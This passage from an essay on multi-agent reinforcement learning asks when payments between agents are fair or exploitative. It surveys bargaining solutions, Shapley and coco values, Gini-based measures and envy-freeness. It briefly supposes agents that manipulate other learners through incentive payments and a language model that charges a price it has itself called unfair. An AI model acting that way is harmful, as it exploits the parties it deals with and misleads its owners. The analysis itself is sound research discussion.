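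Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule in 1975 that avoids this. Each party's gain is proportional to the most it could gain without pushing the other below its disagreement point. In the improved game, each could gain up to 10, so the rule gives them equal gains. A lottery that selects (10, 7) about 77% of the time and (0, 10) otherwise gives them about 7.7 each on average.

A drawback of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is that options nobody would choose can affect the result. In the Escape Room, either agent could gain at most 9, so the rule gives a payment of 5.5, the same as Nash's rule. Suppose the roles are fixed and the experimenters limit payments to 6, which excludes only payments that neither rule would have selected. Nash's rule still gives 5.5. But the lever agent could now gain at most 5, while the door agent could still gain 9, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky payment falls to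 about 4.2.

Two other rules compare the parties' gains directly. The egalitarian rule makes the smaller gain as large as possible, and the utilitarian rule maximises the total payoff. The table shows what each rule recommends with fixed roles in the ordinary game, under LIO's limit of 2, and with no limit but each unit of payment worth only half a unit to the lever agent.

| Rule | Ordinary game | Limit of 2 | Payment worth half |
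|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 5.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 5.5 | 1.9 | 6 |
| Egalitarian | 5.5 | 2 | 7.33 |
| Utilitarian | Any | Any up to 2 | 0 |

In the last column, a payment of 6 leaves the lever agent with 2 and the door agent with 4. Nash's rule allows this unequal split because it does not require units of the two agents' payoffs to be comparable. The egalitarian rule does require this, and it raises the payment until each agent has about 2.67. The utilitarian rule also requires it, but recommends no payment because every transfer wastes half of what the door agent gives up. This leaves the lever agent at −1, so a rule can be impartial between the agents and still recommend unpaid work.

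### More than two agents

In the three-agent Escape Room, which needs two agents at the lever, the surplus is 8. One way to divide it is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Each agent's share is the average amount its arrival adds to what the group can earn when the agents join one at a time in a random order. One or two agents can't get anyone out, so the last to arrive gets credit for all 8. Each agent is last in a third of the possible orders, so under this rule each should net 8/3, or about 2.67. The agent at the door therefore keeps about 2.67 of its 10 and pays each puller about 3.67.

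*Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (Chen, Richley and colleagues, 2026) computes values for this game with two related methods, and both give each agent 2.67.

The Shapley value is less obviously fair when some agents are replaceable. Suppose there is one door agent and two possible lever agents, and only one needs to pull the lever. The surplus is 9. The door agent gets credit for the whole surplus in the four of six arrival orders where it doesn't arrive first, so its share is 6. A lever agent gets credit only when the door agent arrives first and it arrives second, which happens in one order out of six, so each lever agent's share is 1.5. The agent that pulls the lever receives 2.5, and the other lever agent receives 1.5 even though it does nothing.

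In a competitive market, the lever agents would undercut each other until both earned almost nothing. The Shapley value protects them from this, but it also makes the door agent pay a lever agent that did no work and gave up nothing, which might reasonably seem unfair. The best answer is that either lever agent could have done the job, and only chance decided which one did.

### The coco value and threats

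Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) look for the smallest transfers of reward that make cooperation every agent's best choice, which is a separate question from what is fair. With fixed roles in the Escape Room, the door agent would need to hand over barely a tenth of its reward, while an equal split would require it to hand over 55%. Willis and colleagues say it isn't clear how much agents should transfer when they pay for actions, but they mention the coco value as a possible basis for negotiation.

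Nash's rule needs a disagreement point from outside the game, but Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, calculate the whole division from the game itself. They split any two-player game into a cooperative part and a competitive part. If an outcome gives the players *a* and *b*, each gets the average, (*a* + *b*)/2, in the cooperative part. In the competitive part, the first player gets (*a* − *b*)/2 and the second gets (*b* − *a*)/2. A player's coco value (short for "cooperative-competitive") is the highest payoff available in the cooperative part plus the payoff the player can guarantee itself in the competitive part.

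Kalai and Kalai illustrate this with two hot-dog sellers. Customers will buy 40 hot dogs at the airport and 100 at the beach, and sellers at the same place split the customers there equally. The first seller makes $1 per hot dog and the second makes $2. They earn the most together, $240, when the first goes to the airport and the second to the beach, so each starts with half of that, $120. In the competitive part, both go to the beach, where the first would earn $50 and the second $100. Half the difference, $25, moves from the first seller's share to the second's, which makes their coco values $95 and $145. Since the first seller earns only $40 at the airport and the second earns $200 at the beach, the second pays the first $55.

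In this example, each seller would have gone to the beach if it cared only about its own profit. Splitting the $90 gain over that outcome equally gives the same $95 and $145. The competitive part therefore adds no threat that the sellers wouldn't have carried out for their own profit.

The Escape Room with fixed roles also gives the familiar result. The best total is 9, so each agent starts with 4.5. In the competitive part, the lever agent gets 0 if it stays put and −5.5 if it pulls, so it stays put and the split doesn't change. If the door agent acquires a button that lowers the lever agent's payoff by 2 and leaves its own unchanged, it presses the button in the competitive part, which puts the lever agent 2 behind. Half of that difference, 1, is added to the door agent's share and subtracted from the lever agent's, giving them 5.5 and 3.5. The split changes even though the button makes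 neither agent more productive and is never pressed if they agree.

A stronger button has a larger effect:

| Harm the button can do | Coco payment | Lever agent | Door agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 11 | 0 | −1 | 10 |
| 20 | −4.5 | −5.5 | 14.5 |

Under the coco value, the lever agent works without pay if the harm is 11, and also pays the door agent 4.5 if the harm is 20. If pressing the button also harms the door agent, only the difference between the two harms counts, so a threat that hurts both equally has no effect. In an earlier draft, *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games*, Kalai and Kalai (2010) point out that a player's coco value can be lower than what it would get in equilibrium without a deal. Such a division can fail the return test even though both players agreed to follow the formula.

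Kalai and Kalai proved that only the coco value satisfies a set of six conditions, each of which looks harmless on its own. One is that losing an action never benefits a player, and another is that a player who always ends up ahead should get at least as much as its opponent. If a door agent could act only with the button pressed, it would always finish at least 2 ahead of its partner. In outline, these conditions therefore entitle it to a lead of 2, and being free not to press can't reduce that lead. The full proof also has to make up for the reward that pressing the button destroys.

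Kalai and Kalai show that when players can transfer payoffs freely, several earlier schemes for arbitrating between two players, including ones by Nash and the economist Reinhard Selten, give the same result as the coco value. This is good evidence that the coco value measures bargaining strength when players can commit to threats, but weak evidence that it is fair, because the earlier schemes also reward threats.

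### Payments at every step

These examples treat the game as one decision, but learning agents usually act over many steps. *Coco-Q* (Sodomka, Hilliard and colleagues, 2013) defines coco values for two-player games with many states. Agents learn these values with a form of Q-learning, which estimates the return from each action in each state, and the learning provably converges.

Chen and colleagues extend the idea to more players and give a formula for the payments. At each step, an agent receives its value in the current state, minus its immediate reward, minus its discounted value in the next state. If the result is negative, the agent pays. Suppose the lever agent has to pull twice before the door opens, with a reward of -1 for each pull. The surplus is 8, so without discounting each agent's value at the start is 4. After the first pull, only one more is needed, so the remaining surplus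 is 9 and each agent's value is 4.5.

| Step | Lever agent's value before | Its reward | Its value afterwards | Payment to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pull | 4 | −1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Second pull | 4.5 | −1 | 0 | 5.5 |

The lever agent receives 6 in total and nets 4, which is also its partner's net gain. If the arrangement collapses after the first pull, each agent has lost 0.5. LIO payments don't guarantee equal gains or losses, because the giver chooses them for their effect on its own return.

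The payments add up to zero across the agents, but if chance affects the next state, payments based on what actually happened do so only on average. Chen and colleagues also require "Markov consistency", which means that an agent's value in each state must equal its value in a one-step game where the payoffs are the immediate rewards plus the values in the next state. An agent's share therefore depends on the current state, not on how the agents reached it. These conditions don't force anyone to pay. In the example, the door agent owes most of the money at the second pull, so the lever agent needs a binding agreement or some other reason to trust the door agent.

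For two players, the values are unique because their sum depends only on the cooperative problem, their difference depends only on the competitive one, and repeated calculation converges to a single answer for each. With more players, Chen and colleagues use the Harsanyi–Shapley value, for which *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) provides an axiomatic foundation. This value is based on how far each possible group could finish ahead of everyone else if the two sides fought, and it combines those margins in the same way as the Shapley value. It can be calculated step by step or by working out each group's threats over the whole remaining game. The two methods agree for two players but not always for three.

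The difference between the two methods can be large. In one of Chen and colleagues' games, three agents cross a grid to reach their own goals. One starts closer to its goal than the others, and under both methods the other two also have to pay it to let them reach theirs. That agent receives 88.3 in total with the step-by-step method and 64.0 with the other.

### Should the hiker pay half a million dollars?

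Under an equal split of the $1 million surplus, the hiker in the desert would pay about $500,000 for the water. This standard has the awkward result that $1,000 is a bargain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that an unequal division of the surplus cannot explain every case of exploitation.

A defender of the equal split could reply that death is the wrong disagreement point. If the seller has a duty to provide water at its ordinary price of $5, the parties should start from that sale, and there is no further surplus to divide. This gives the right price, but the price comes entirely from the duty to rescue rather than from the equal split.

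Another reply is that dollars are a poor measure of what the hiker gains. But under Nash's rule, accounting for need can leave the needier party with less. Suppose the first units of reward matter most to the lever agent, so that its benefit is the square root of its net return. The product to maximise is then √(*x* − 1) × (10 − *x*), and the payment falls from 5.5 to 4, leaving the lever agent with a net 3 and its partner with 6. An agent that badly needs a small gain does worse because it has more to fear from losing the deal. Nash's rule may be a good prediction of how people bargain, but it is an odd standard of fairness.

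### Disagreement points that someone has rigged

The result of every rule that uses a disagreement point depends on how that point came about. Suppose a worker could earn $6 an hour elsewhere, and an employer would gain $10 an hour, before wages, from hiring the worker. An equal split of the gains gives a wage of $8. If the employer first sabotages the other workplace, so that the worker could earn only $2 there, an equal split gives a wage of $6. The employer gains $2 an hour from the sabotage, even though the split is still equal. To correct this, an arbitrator has to use the alternative that the worker would have had without the sabotage, which requires judging which past acts were unjust.

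A rule that rewards threats also encourages agents to acquire them. Suppose either agent in the Escape Room can build the button that does a harm of 2, and building it lowers that agent's reward by 0.9. An agent that builds one alone gets 5.5 − 0.9 = 4.6, which is more than the 4.5 it gets if neither builds one. If both build one, the threats cancel out and each gets 3.6, but an agent that doesn't build one when its partner does gets 3.5. The rule for sharing the gains from cooperation therefore creates a new social dilemma, in which each agent does better by building a button whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had.

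Using a disagreement point at which each agent pursues its own return solves this problem only if the door agent gains nothing from pressing the button. It then has no reason to press it, and the split returns to 4.5 each. If pressing the button earned the door agent even 0.01, it would press it, and the lever agent's share would drop to about 3.5. It seems fairer to compensate the door agent for the 0.01 it gives up and ignore the harm it could do.

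Defenders of the coco value can answer that a powerful agent won't accept arbitration that ignores its power. This may be true, but it applies equally to a blackmailer, and few people would call the blackmailer's price fair.

The rules also need accurate information. If the lever agent convinces its partner that pulling costs 3 when it really costs 1, the surplus appears to be 7 and an equal split gives a payment of 6.5. The lever agent then nets 5.5 instead of 4.5, so exaggerating its cost by 2 earns it an extra 1. Kalai and Kalai avoid much of this problem by considering only private information that the players can check after the game.

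### Agents with different ideas of fairness

Even well-informed agents that want a fair outcome can fail to agree on one. Stastny and colleagues give an example in which two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. The utilitarian rule favours B, which has the higher total of 5, and the egalitarian rule favours S, where the worse-off player gets 2. Nash's rule favours a coin toss between B and S, which gives the players averages of 3 and 1.5. If the first player follows the utilitarian rule and the second follows the egalitarian rule, the first chooses B, the second chooses S, and both get nothing.

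This problem is less serious when the players' positions are symmetric. Stastny and colleagues point out that every impartial rule then allows the players to toss a fair coin between the two best outcomes. In the Escape Room, a coin toss over who pulls the lever gives each player 4.5 on average without any payment.

Stastny and colleagues tested how much such disagreements affect learning agents by training pairs separately and then having them play together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and another game with one obvious way to cooperate, the agents usually cooperated. In games like the one with B and S, they did somewhat worse even when they had the same idea of fairness, and much worse when they had different ones.

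Some agents also mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating. In one game, two agents had to collect coins together, which benefited one more than the other. An egalitarian agent would let the one that benefited less take an extra coin now and then. A utilitarian agent that punished defectors treated some of these moves as defection and retaliated.

Stastny and colleagues then gave agents a set of acceptable rules. An agent that noticed its partner following another reasonable rule would pick again from its own set instead of punishing it. Pairs failed to coordinate only when their sets had no rule in common. But this flexibility can be exploited. An agent that accepts either rule follows the egalitarian one if its partner accepts nothing else. In the game with B and S, a flexible first player would get 2 instead of 4, and its stubborn partner would get 2 instead of 1. If the players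 insist on different rules, neither gets anything.

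## Do unequal returns show that someone is being exploited?

Unequal returns do not by themselves show that an agent is being exploited. Agents can end up unequal without anyone treating them unfairly, and an exploited agent can earn as much as its partner. Researchers who train groups of agents still often compare the agents' returns with one another. This is simpler than comparing each return with a baseline or a fair share, which people disagree about, because it takes no second training run and no theory of what each agent was owed. In the original Escape Room, for example, the gap is easy to see, since a payment of 1.1 leaves the lever agent with 0.1 and the door agent with 8.9.

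### Three ways to compare agents

The Gini index, which the statistician Corrado Gini introduced in 1912, measures how unequal a set of returns is. For *N* agents with returns *R*,

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| / (2*N* Σᵢ *R*ᵢ).

The top adds up the differences between all pairs of agents, counting each pair twice, and the bottom scales the result by the total return. *G* is 0 if all returns are equal. Researchers often report 1 − *G*, so that a higher number means more equality. With two agents and no negative returns, this score runs from 0.5 to 1. In the Escape Room, payments included, it comes to:

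| Payment | Lever agent | Door agent | 1 − Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 0.83 |
| 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 0.61 |

The Gini index is the same for payments of 2 and 9 because it doesn't depend on which agent is ahead. It is also misleading when some returns are negative. In Chelărescu's Cleanup experiment, returns of about +100 for the cleaner and −60 for the harvester give an index of 2, four times its normal maximum for two agents.

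*A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) distinguishes measures like this one, which describe only the distribution, from welfare functions, which also count how much there is to share. One such function, α-fairness, gives an agent with return *z* a value of *z*^(1−α)/(1 − α), or log *z* if α is 1, and adds up the values. If α is 0, the sum is the total return. Higher values of α give more weight to poorer agents, and α = 1 gives Nash's bargaining rule with a disagreement point of zero. In the earlier example where each unit of payment is worth only half a unit to the lever agent, the payment that maximizes the sum rises from 0 at α = 0 to 6 at α = 1, and approaches the egalitarian rule's 7.33 as α becomes very large. At α = 2 it is 6.69, which leaves the lever agent with 2.34 and the door agent with 3.31.

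In *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) train agents on an objective of this kind because training on total reward alone often produces leaders and followers with very unequal rewards.

An arrangement is envy-free if no agent would rather have another agent's place in it. If either agent in the Escape Room could take either role, the lever agent would envy its partner at any payment below 5.5. Now suppose pulling the lever costs one agent 1 and the other 3, and the first agent pulls it for a payment of 6.5. It nets 5.5 and its partner nets 3.5, but the partner doesn't envy it, because the partner would also net 3.5 by pulling the lever for 6.5. Each agent judges both places by its own costs, so envy-freeness doesn't depend on comparing one agent's rewards with another's.

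### Agents that dislike inequality

Hughes and colleagues built a dislike of inequality into the agents themselves. They adapted a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed to explain human behaviour:

*U*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *a*/(*N* − 1) × Σⱼ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − *b*/(*N* − 1) × Σⱼ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0).

Here *r* is an agent's reward from the game and *U* is the reward it learns from. The weight *a* sets the penalty for earning less than the other agents, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy, and *b* sets the penalty for earning more, which they compare to guilt. They got their strongest results with *a* = 5 and *b* = 0.05.

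With these weights and a payment of 2 in the Escape Room, the lever agent's reward of 1 becomes 1 − 5 × 7 = −34, so it would rather stay put. The door agent's reward falls only from 8 to 7.65. Paying one more unit would lower the door agent's reward by 1 and narrow the gap by 2, which would reduce its penalty for the gap by 2*b*. It would therefore pay the extra unit voluntarily only if *b* were above 0.5.

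In longer games, agents collect rewards at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. Each apple then affects the comparison for many steps, and even a small weight can change behaviour. In their tests with groups of five, guilt worked well in Cleanup. Two agents consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group's return was high. An agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its guilt by cleaning, because cleaning makes more apples grow for the others. Envy did not help in this game.

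In Harvest, where agents have to leave apples for later, the results were reversed. Guilt helped a little when all five agents had it, while one envious agent was enough to make the harvest sustainable, because it fined agents that took too much. Each fine took 1 unit of reward from the sender and 50 from the target, so the group lost a lot of reward to fines.

Guilt in Cleanup worked only if a large part of the group had it. Hughes and colleagues warn that their "guilty agents are quite exploitable", because selfish partners can collect apples without cleaning. The researchers also gave agents a button that transferred some of their apples to another player. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often than selfish ones, although pressing it could only reduce their own apples. A dislike of being ahead therefore protects an agent's partners but not the agent itself.

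### Equal rewards for unequal agents

This approach treats any difference in rewards as a sign that someone is behaving badly. That is reasonable if the agents are identical, but Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, show that it can backfire when they are not. They changed two games so that some agents earned more than others for the same behaviour. In their version of Harvest, five agents earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. In Coins, two agents collect coins of two colours, and each loses reward when the other takes a coin of its colour. One agent earned 0.5 per coin and lost 1 each time this happened, while the other earned 1.5 and lost 3. In further versions, the rewards were equal but some agents' actions had larger effects, for example because they had a wider beam for knocking others out of the game for 25 steps.

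In Harvest, Demir and colleagues set the envy weight to 3. Suppose every agent has picked ten apples and no rewards have faded yet. A low-reward agent has earned 5, and five of the nine others have each earned 10 more. Its penalty is 3/9 × 50, or about 17, although all the agents have behaved identically. In the experiment, the low-reward agents stopped moving and the high-reward agents took the remaining apples. Another method penalises an agent when its reward differs from the average of the others. Under that method, the low-reward agents targeted the high-reward ones with the beam, since removing them narrowed the gap.

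Demir and colleagues made three changes. They rescaled each agent's running total to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values that agent had reached. They penalized more influential agents more heavily for inequality, with a weight three times as high for the high-reward agent in Coins and 1.5 times as high in Harvest. They also let agents rely on what they saw nearby and on estimates passed between them, so agents no longer had to know everyone's rewards at every step.

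Their example of rescaling is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player gets five extra years in prison whatever happens, because of a prior conviction. If this player betrays a loyal partner, it gets 5 years and the partner gets 3, so the betrayer looks like the victim before rescaling. After rescaling, the betrayer scores 1 and the partner 0. If both cooperate, both score 0.67.

Over ten training runs, the revised methods led both agents in Coins to collect only their own coins, and did so faster than the original methods. In Harvest, the low-reward agents no longer singled out the others. Demir and colleagues tested the three changes together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

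Rescaling each agent's return to its own past range can distinguish cooperation from defection, but it would be a poor test for exploitation. Suppose a lever agent has always netted between −1 and 0.1, and its partner between −1 and 10. A payment of 1.1 leaves the lever agent with 0.1, the top of its range, so it scores 1. Its partner nets 8.9 and scores 0.9. The lever agent counts as better off on this scale, despite netting far less, because it has never netted more than 0.1.

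### A payer that aims for equality

*Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) studies an agent, the principal, that keeps what other agents produce and pays them a share of it. These workers differ in skill, but the principal can't see how skilled each one is and has to offer them all the same share. A worker that rejects the offer gets nothing and bears no cost. The principal learns to maximise its own profit minus a penalty for the variance in accumulated reward across the workers and itself.

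The comparison has to include the principal. If it covered only the workers, a principal that kept everything would look perfectly fair, because the workers would be equally poor. The profit term also matters. Tłuczek and colleagues proved that a principal that minimized only variance would do at least as well by offering terms so bad that everyone rejected them, since all parties would then have nothing.

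They tested the method in a coin-collecting game with two workers, averaging over five runs:

| Arrangement | Total reward | 1 − Gini | Poorest party |
|---|---|---|---|
| No principal | 44.6 | 0.952 | 18.0 |
| Principal maximises profit | 3.4 | 0.200 | −0.2 |
| Fixed share of two thirds | 45.5 | 0.947 | 11.2 |
| Profit minus variance penalty | 45.5 | 0.992 | 14.7 |

The purely selfish principal did badly even for itself, because production collapsed. The variance penalty produced almost perfect equality without reducing the total, although a simple fixed share came close.

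The first and last rows complicate this success. Without a principal, the two workers had 44.6 between them. With the fairest contract, which scored 0.992 for equality, the workers and the principal shared 45.5 almost equally. That left the workers with at most 30.8, about 14 less than they had without a principal. An equal third might be reasonable if the principal owned the coins or contributed something the game leaves out. As with the keys in the Escape Room, that can't be determined from the rewards alone.

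In a second, more complex game, agents gather resources, trade and build houses. The results show that measures of equality can conflict with the interests of the poorest. The poorest party ended with 75.5 under a small variance penalty and 38.3 under the fixed share. Yet the fixed share scored slightly higher on 1 − Gini (0.917 against 0.913) and had less than half the variance. The exact figures are uncertain because results varied a lot between runs, but an unequal arrangement can clearly be better for everyone in it.

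### The cost of avoiding envy

A payer that can offer each agent different terms may want to ensure that none envies another's. *Envy-free Policy Teaching to Multiple Agents* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) studies a teacher who changes several agents' rewards so that each follows a chosen policy. The agents work in separate copies of the same environment. In the simplest example, one agent dislikes the desired action and needs a bonus of 1 to take it, while another would take it for nothing. The cheapest plan pays only the reluctant agent, so the willing one has reason to feel cheated.

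Gan and colleagues define three levels of envy-freeness. The weakest requires that no agent would earn more with another agent's bonuses and penalties while following the chosen policy. The middle level requires that this also hold if the agent could change its policy after receiving the other's bonuses and penalties. The strongest requires that every agent receive the same bonuses and penalties.

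A teacher that can use penalties can always achieve even the strongest level, but one that can only give bonuses may be unable to achieve even the weakest. Gan and colleagues prove this limit on bonuses with two agents that have the same rewards but discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, so they value delayed bonuses very differently. If all agents have the same discount factor, bonuses alone are enough.

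They also worked out how much envy-freeness can multiply the teacher's cost, which they measure by the size of the changes to the rewards rather than the amount paid out. Here *n* is the number of agents, *m* is the number of combinations of state and action, and *λ* is a limit on 1/(1 − discount factor), which is 10 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. In the worst case, the multiple grows in proportion to:

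| Level of envy-freeness | Penalties allowed | Bonuses only, same discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | *λ*√*m* | *λn*√*m* |
| Middle or strongest | *λn*√*m* | *λ*²*n*√*m* |

Envy-freeness can cost a principal far more when the principal also decides who does which task. *Algorithmic Fair Contracts* (2025) proves that there is no limit to the factor by which envy-freeness can then reduce the principal's revenue, even with two agents. *Strict Fairness at What Cost?* (Castiglioni, Chen and Li, 2026) shows that separate subsidies to individual agents limit this factor, but the limit grows roughly as *n*ⁿ for *n* agents, which is 3,125 for five agents.

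### Equal but exploited

The proof that penalties always work also shows that an envy-free scheme can rely entirely on threats. Gan and colleagues' teacher threatens every agent with the same enormous penalty for departing from the chosen policy and pays nothing for following it. All the agents obey, so the teacher never imposes the penalty. If this scheme were applied to two lever agents in separate Escape Rooms, both would pull the lever without payment and end at −1. Their returns would be equal and neither would envy the other's terms, even though both would be acting under threat.

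Agents can also receive equal returns for unequal work. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup. They measured equality of both reward and labour with a version of 1 − Gini that runs from 0 to 1 for any group size. Agents with Hughes and colleagues' inequality aversion scored 0.60 for equality of reward but only 0.22 for equality of cleaning. In seven of ten runs, one agent did nearly all the cleaning. Wei and colleagues found that these agents reduced inequality mainly by leaving apples for the cleaner rather than by sharing the work.

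Whether that is unfair depends on what the cleaner loses by cleaning. The game has no penalty for cleaning, so the cleaner loses only time it could have spent collecting apples, and the apples its partner leaves for it could be fair compensation. If each shot of the cleaning beam also used up battery or wore out a robot, the cleaner would have a real loss that apple counts don't include. One remedy is to measure the work directly. *AdaFair-MARL* (2025) does this by training agents under a constraint on how they divide the workload.

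Returns can also be equal because everyone does badly. In Harvest, Wei and colleagues' selfish agents stripped the field of apples, yet they scored 0.99 for equality, higher than any other method. Agents trained with Wei and colleagues' own method scored 0.96 and collected almost 50% more than the selfish agents. The methods were compared on a single random seed in this game, so the small difference in equality means little, but near-perfect equality clearly didn't require cooperation.

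### Unequal but not exploited

Suppose two agents pick apples in separate fields and never affect each other. One is faster and picks ten apples while the other picks two. Their returns are very unequal, but neither has exploited the other. Differences in effort can also make returns unequal. If two agents get the same hourly pay and one works four times as long, it earns four times as much.

Unequal returns may not matter to the agent that earns less. Wei and colleagues also trained pairs in which each agent learned from the average of both agents' rewards. In all ten runs, one agent cleaned and the other collected almost everything, so the pair scored only 0.06 for equality. But because they learned from the average, the cleaner gained as much from its partner's apples as its partner did. If both agents belong to the same owner, it is hard to identify a victim. The inequality would matter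 if the agents had different owners who had agreed to keep whatever their own agents collected, because the cleaner's owner would get almost nothing.

To separate innocent differences from suspicious ones, a researcher can compare only agents that are alike in the ways that should matter. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a measure called conditional statistical parity. In its simulated hospital, patients with a mobility impairment are compared with those without one, but only within the same level of medical priority. For payments, the researcher would compare agents that do the same work at the same cost. If one lever agent receives 1.1 and another receives 5.5, a difference in roles can't explain the gap. The comparison still depends on someone's judgement of which differences are legitimate, and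 it shows no disparity if every lever agent receives 1.1.

### When a measure of inequality is useful

A gap in returns is a good reason to look more closely at a case. The measures take little compute, so a researcher could track them throughout training and investigate when the gap suddenly widens, perhaps because a giver has stopped paying. The researcher could then check what the poorer agent would have earned by refusing, how much its work reduced its own reward, and who set the terms.

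The measures are less reliable for finding individual victims in a large group. Suppose 99 agents each earn 9, while one agent pulls a lever for nothing and ends at −1. The equality score is still 0.989. Reporting the lowest return as well would reveal the problem.

Inequality is informative when judging a whole population. Someone who designs a market for thousands of agents may reasonably want to prevent a few of them from getting most of the gains, even if every deal is fair. But the designer should also look at the level of returns. In La Malfa and colleagues' hospital, the policy with the smallest gap between impaired and unimpaired patients treated about 69 people a day, while another policy with a gap 1.7 times as large treated 240.

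## Does it matter how the payment changes the recipient?

Two lever agents could each pull the lever for a payment of 2 and finish with a return of 1. One might pull because it compared the payment with the cost, and the other because earlier payments had trained it to pull. The agents are the same in terms of baselines, fair shares and inequality. Some philosophers would still distinguish between them, because they think exploitation depends on how one party gets the other to act as well as on what each ends up with.

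### Offers and updates

Someone who receives an offer can weigh it against the alternatives, decline it, and remain unchanged. But a LIO payment arrives after the recipient has chosen its action, and changes how the recipient chooses in later episodes.

Suppose a learner pulls a lever half the time. Each pull reduces its reward by 1, but it receives a payment of 2 per pull. In a simple two-action model with a learning rate of 1, an average update raises its probability of pulling to about 0.56. If the payments then stop, it can expect to lose 0.56 in the next episode. An agent that pulled only because it had accepted an offer would stop when the offer ended and lose nothing.

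The update does include a crude comparison of gains and losses. Yang and colleagues show that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the push towards cooperating is proportional to the payment for cooperating, minus the payment for defecting, minus the 1 point the recipient would gain by defecting. But the comparison covers only the current terms, while the giver looks ahead to the recipient's next policy.

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines shaping as acting to manipulate another player's learning dynamics, and so its later behaviour. Yang and colleagues count LIO as a form of shaping. An agent that shapes others only through its moves must sometimes cooperate to reward cooperation. A LIO agent can make payments separately from its moves, so it can pay others to cooperate while it defects.

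Pay changes people too. A long job can leave someone with habits and skills that suit no other employer. The difference between workers and learning agents is one of degree, but it is large because workers can foresee some of these changes and bargain over them.

### What could count as consent?

Consent normally matters because the person could have withheld it. A learner of this kind always moves towards the paid action when the payment is large enough, so even if that movement counts as consent, it lacks what normally makes consent matter.

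The recipient's behaviour after training isn't good evidence of consent either. Ward (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, considers a manipulator that can make any target behave in any way and doesn't care which target behaves in which way. Ward proves that an observer then learns nothing about a target's reward function from the target's behaviour. This holds even if the manipulator doesn't act, as long as the observer can't tell whether it did. LIO givers have much less control, so a recipient's behaviour usually reveals something about its reward function, but an agent that keeps pulling the lever may not be benefiting.

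A more demanding standard is what the agent would have chosen before the first payment if it had known everything that would follow. For an agent that only maximises its return, applying this standard means comparing returns again. In the earlier example of 600 paid episodes and 400 unpaid ones, a fully informed agent would prefer the whole arrangement to nothing, since it ends up 200 ahead. But it would also prefer to leave after episode 600, so its hypothetical consent to the whole arrangement doesn't show that it would agree to the unpaid part.

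The people behind an agent can consent more straightforwardly. A firm that knowingly released an agent that learns from other agents' payments would be consenting to a risk, but not to any particular terms. In the review of deception, Chelărescu raises a similar concern about central planners like the one Baumann and colleagues designed. Even a planner built with good intentions poses an ethical problem if agents can't refuse its rewards and punishments and nobody can inspect the model behind them.

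### Domination

The philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis treats exploitation as a kind of domination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that A dominates B by getting B to treat A's power over B as a reason to do what A wants. If A does this to enrich itself, A exploits B, even if the terms are fair.

The lever agent has no representation of its partner's power, so it can't take that power as a reason for anything. A language-model agent fits the definition of domination better if it reads that a supplier will cut it off unless it accepts a worse price, and gives in for that reason. Oddly, this means that the agent that could have refused is dominated, but the simple learner that can't resist is not.

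A looser reading would count power as a reason whenever behaviour depends on it. In Cleanup, the harvester would dominate the cleaner, because it controls nearly all of the cleaner's return. The harvester might even count as an exploiter, since Vrousalis requires only that the act be geared towards enrichment. Yet in Chelărescu's experiment the cleaner ended up far better off than the harvester. The philosopher Richard Arneson objects that using someone's weakness for gain is wrong only if the terms are also unfair, and the cleaner's high pay supports his objection.

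### Can an optimiser exploit anyone?

Ferguson adds a condition about the exploiter's state of mind. He holds that A exploits B if A gains unfairly from B and believes, or ought to believe, that the gain wrongs B. He argues that, on the best theories of fairness, most deals are at least slightly unfair, and often nobody knows which side is gaining too much. A charge of exploitation normally implies blame, but blaming either side in such cases would make little sense. The words "ought to" cover people such as slaveholders who sincerely believed in a natural hierarchy of races but ignored plain evidence against it.

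LIO's incentive function computes payments from observations and actions. It has no beliefs about what it owes anyone and can't form any, so it can't be negligent either. On Ferguson's account, it therefore can't exploit the lever agent.

An agent's designer or owner might know that it exploits others. Yang and colleagues warned in 2020 that an agent could misuse its incentive function, so a firm that profits from such an agent today can't easily claim it didn't know the risk. If a language model writes that a price is unfair and then charges it, people may dispute whether the model believes what it wrote, but its owner could have read it.

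The awareness condition is plausible as an account of blame, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to change a payment scheme, because the lever agent loses the same amount whatever its partner believes.

### Vulnerability, whatever its source

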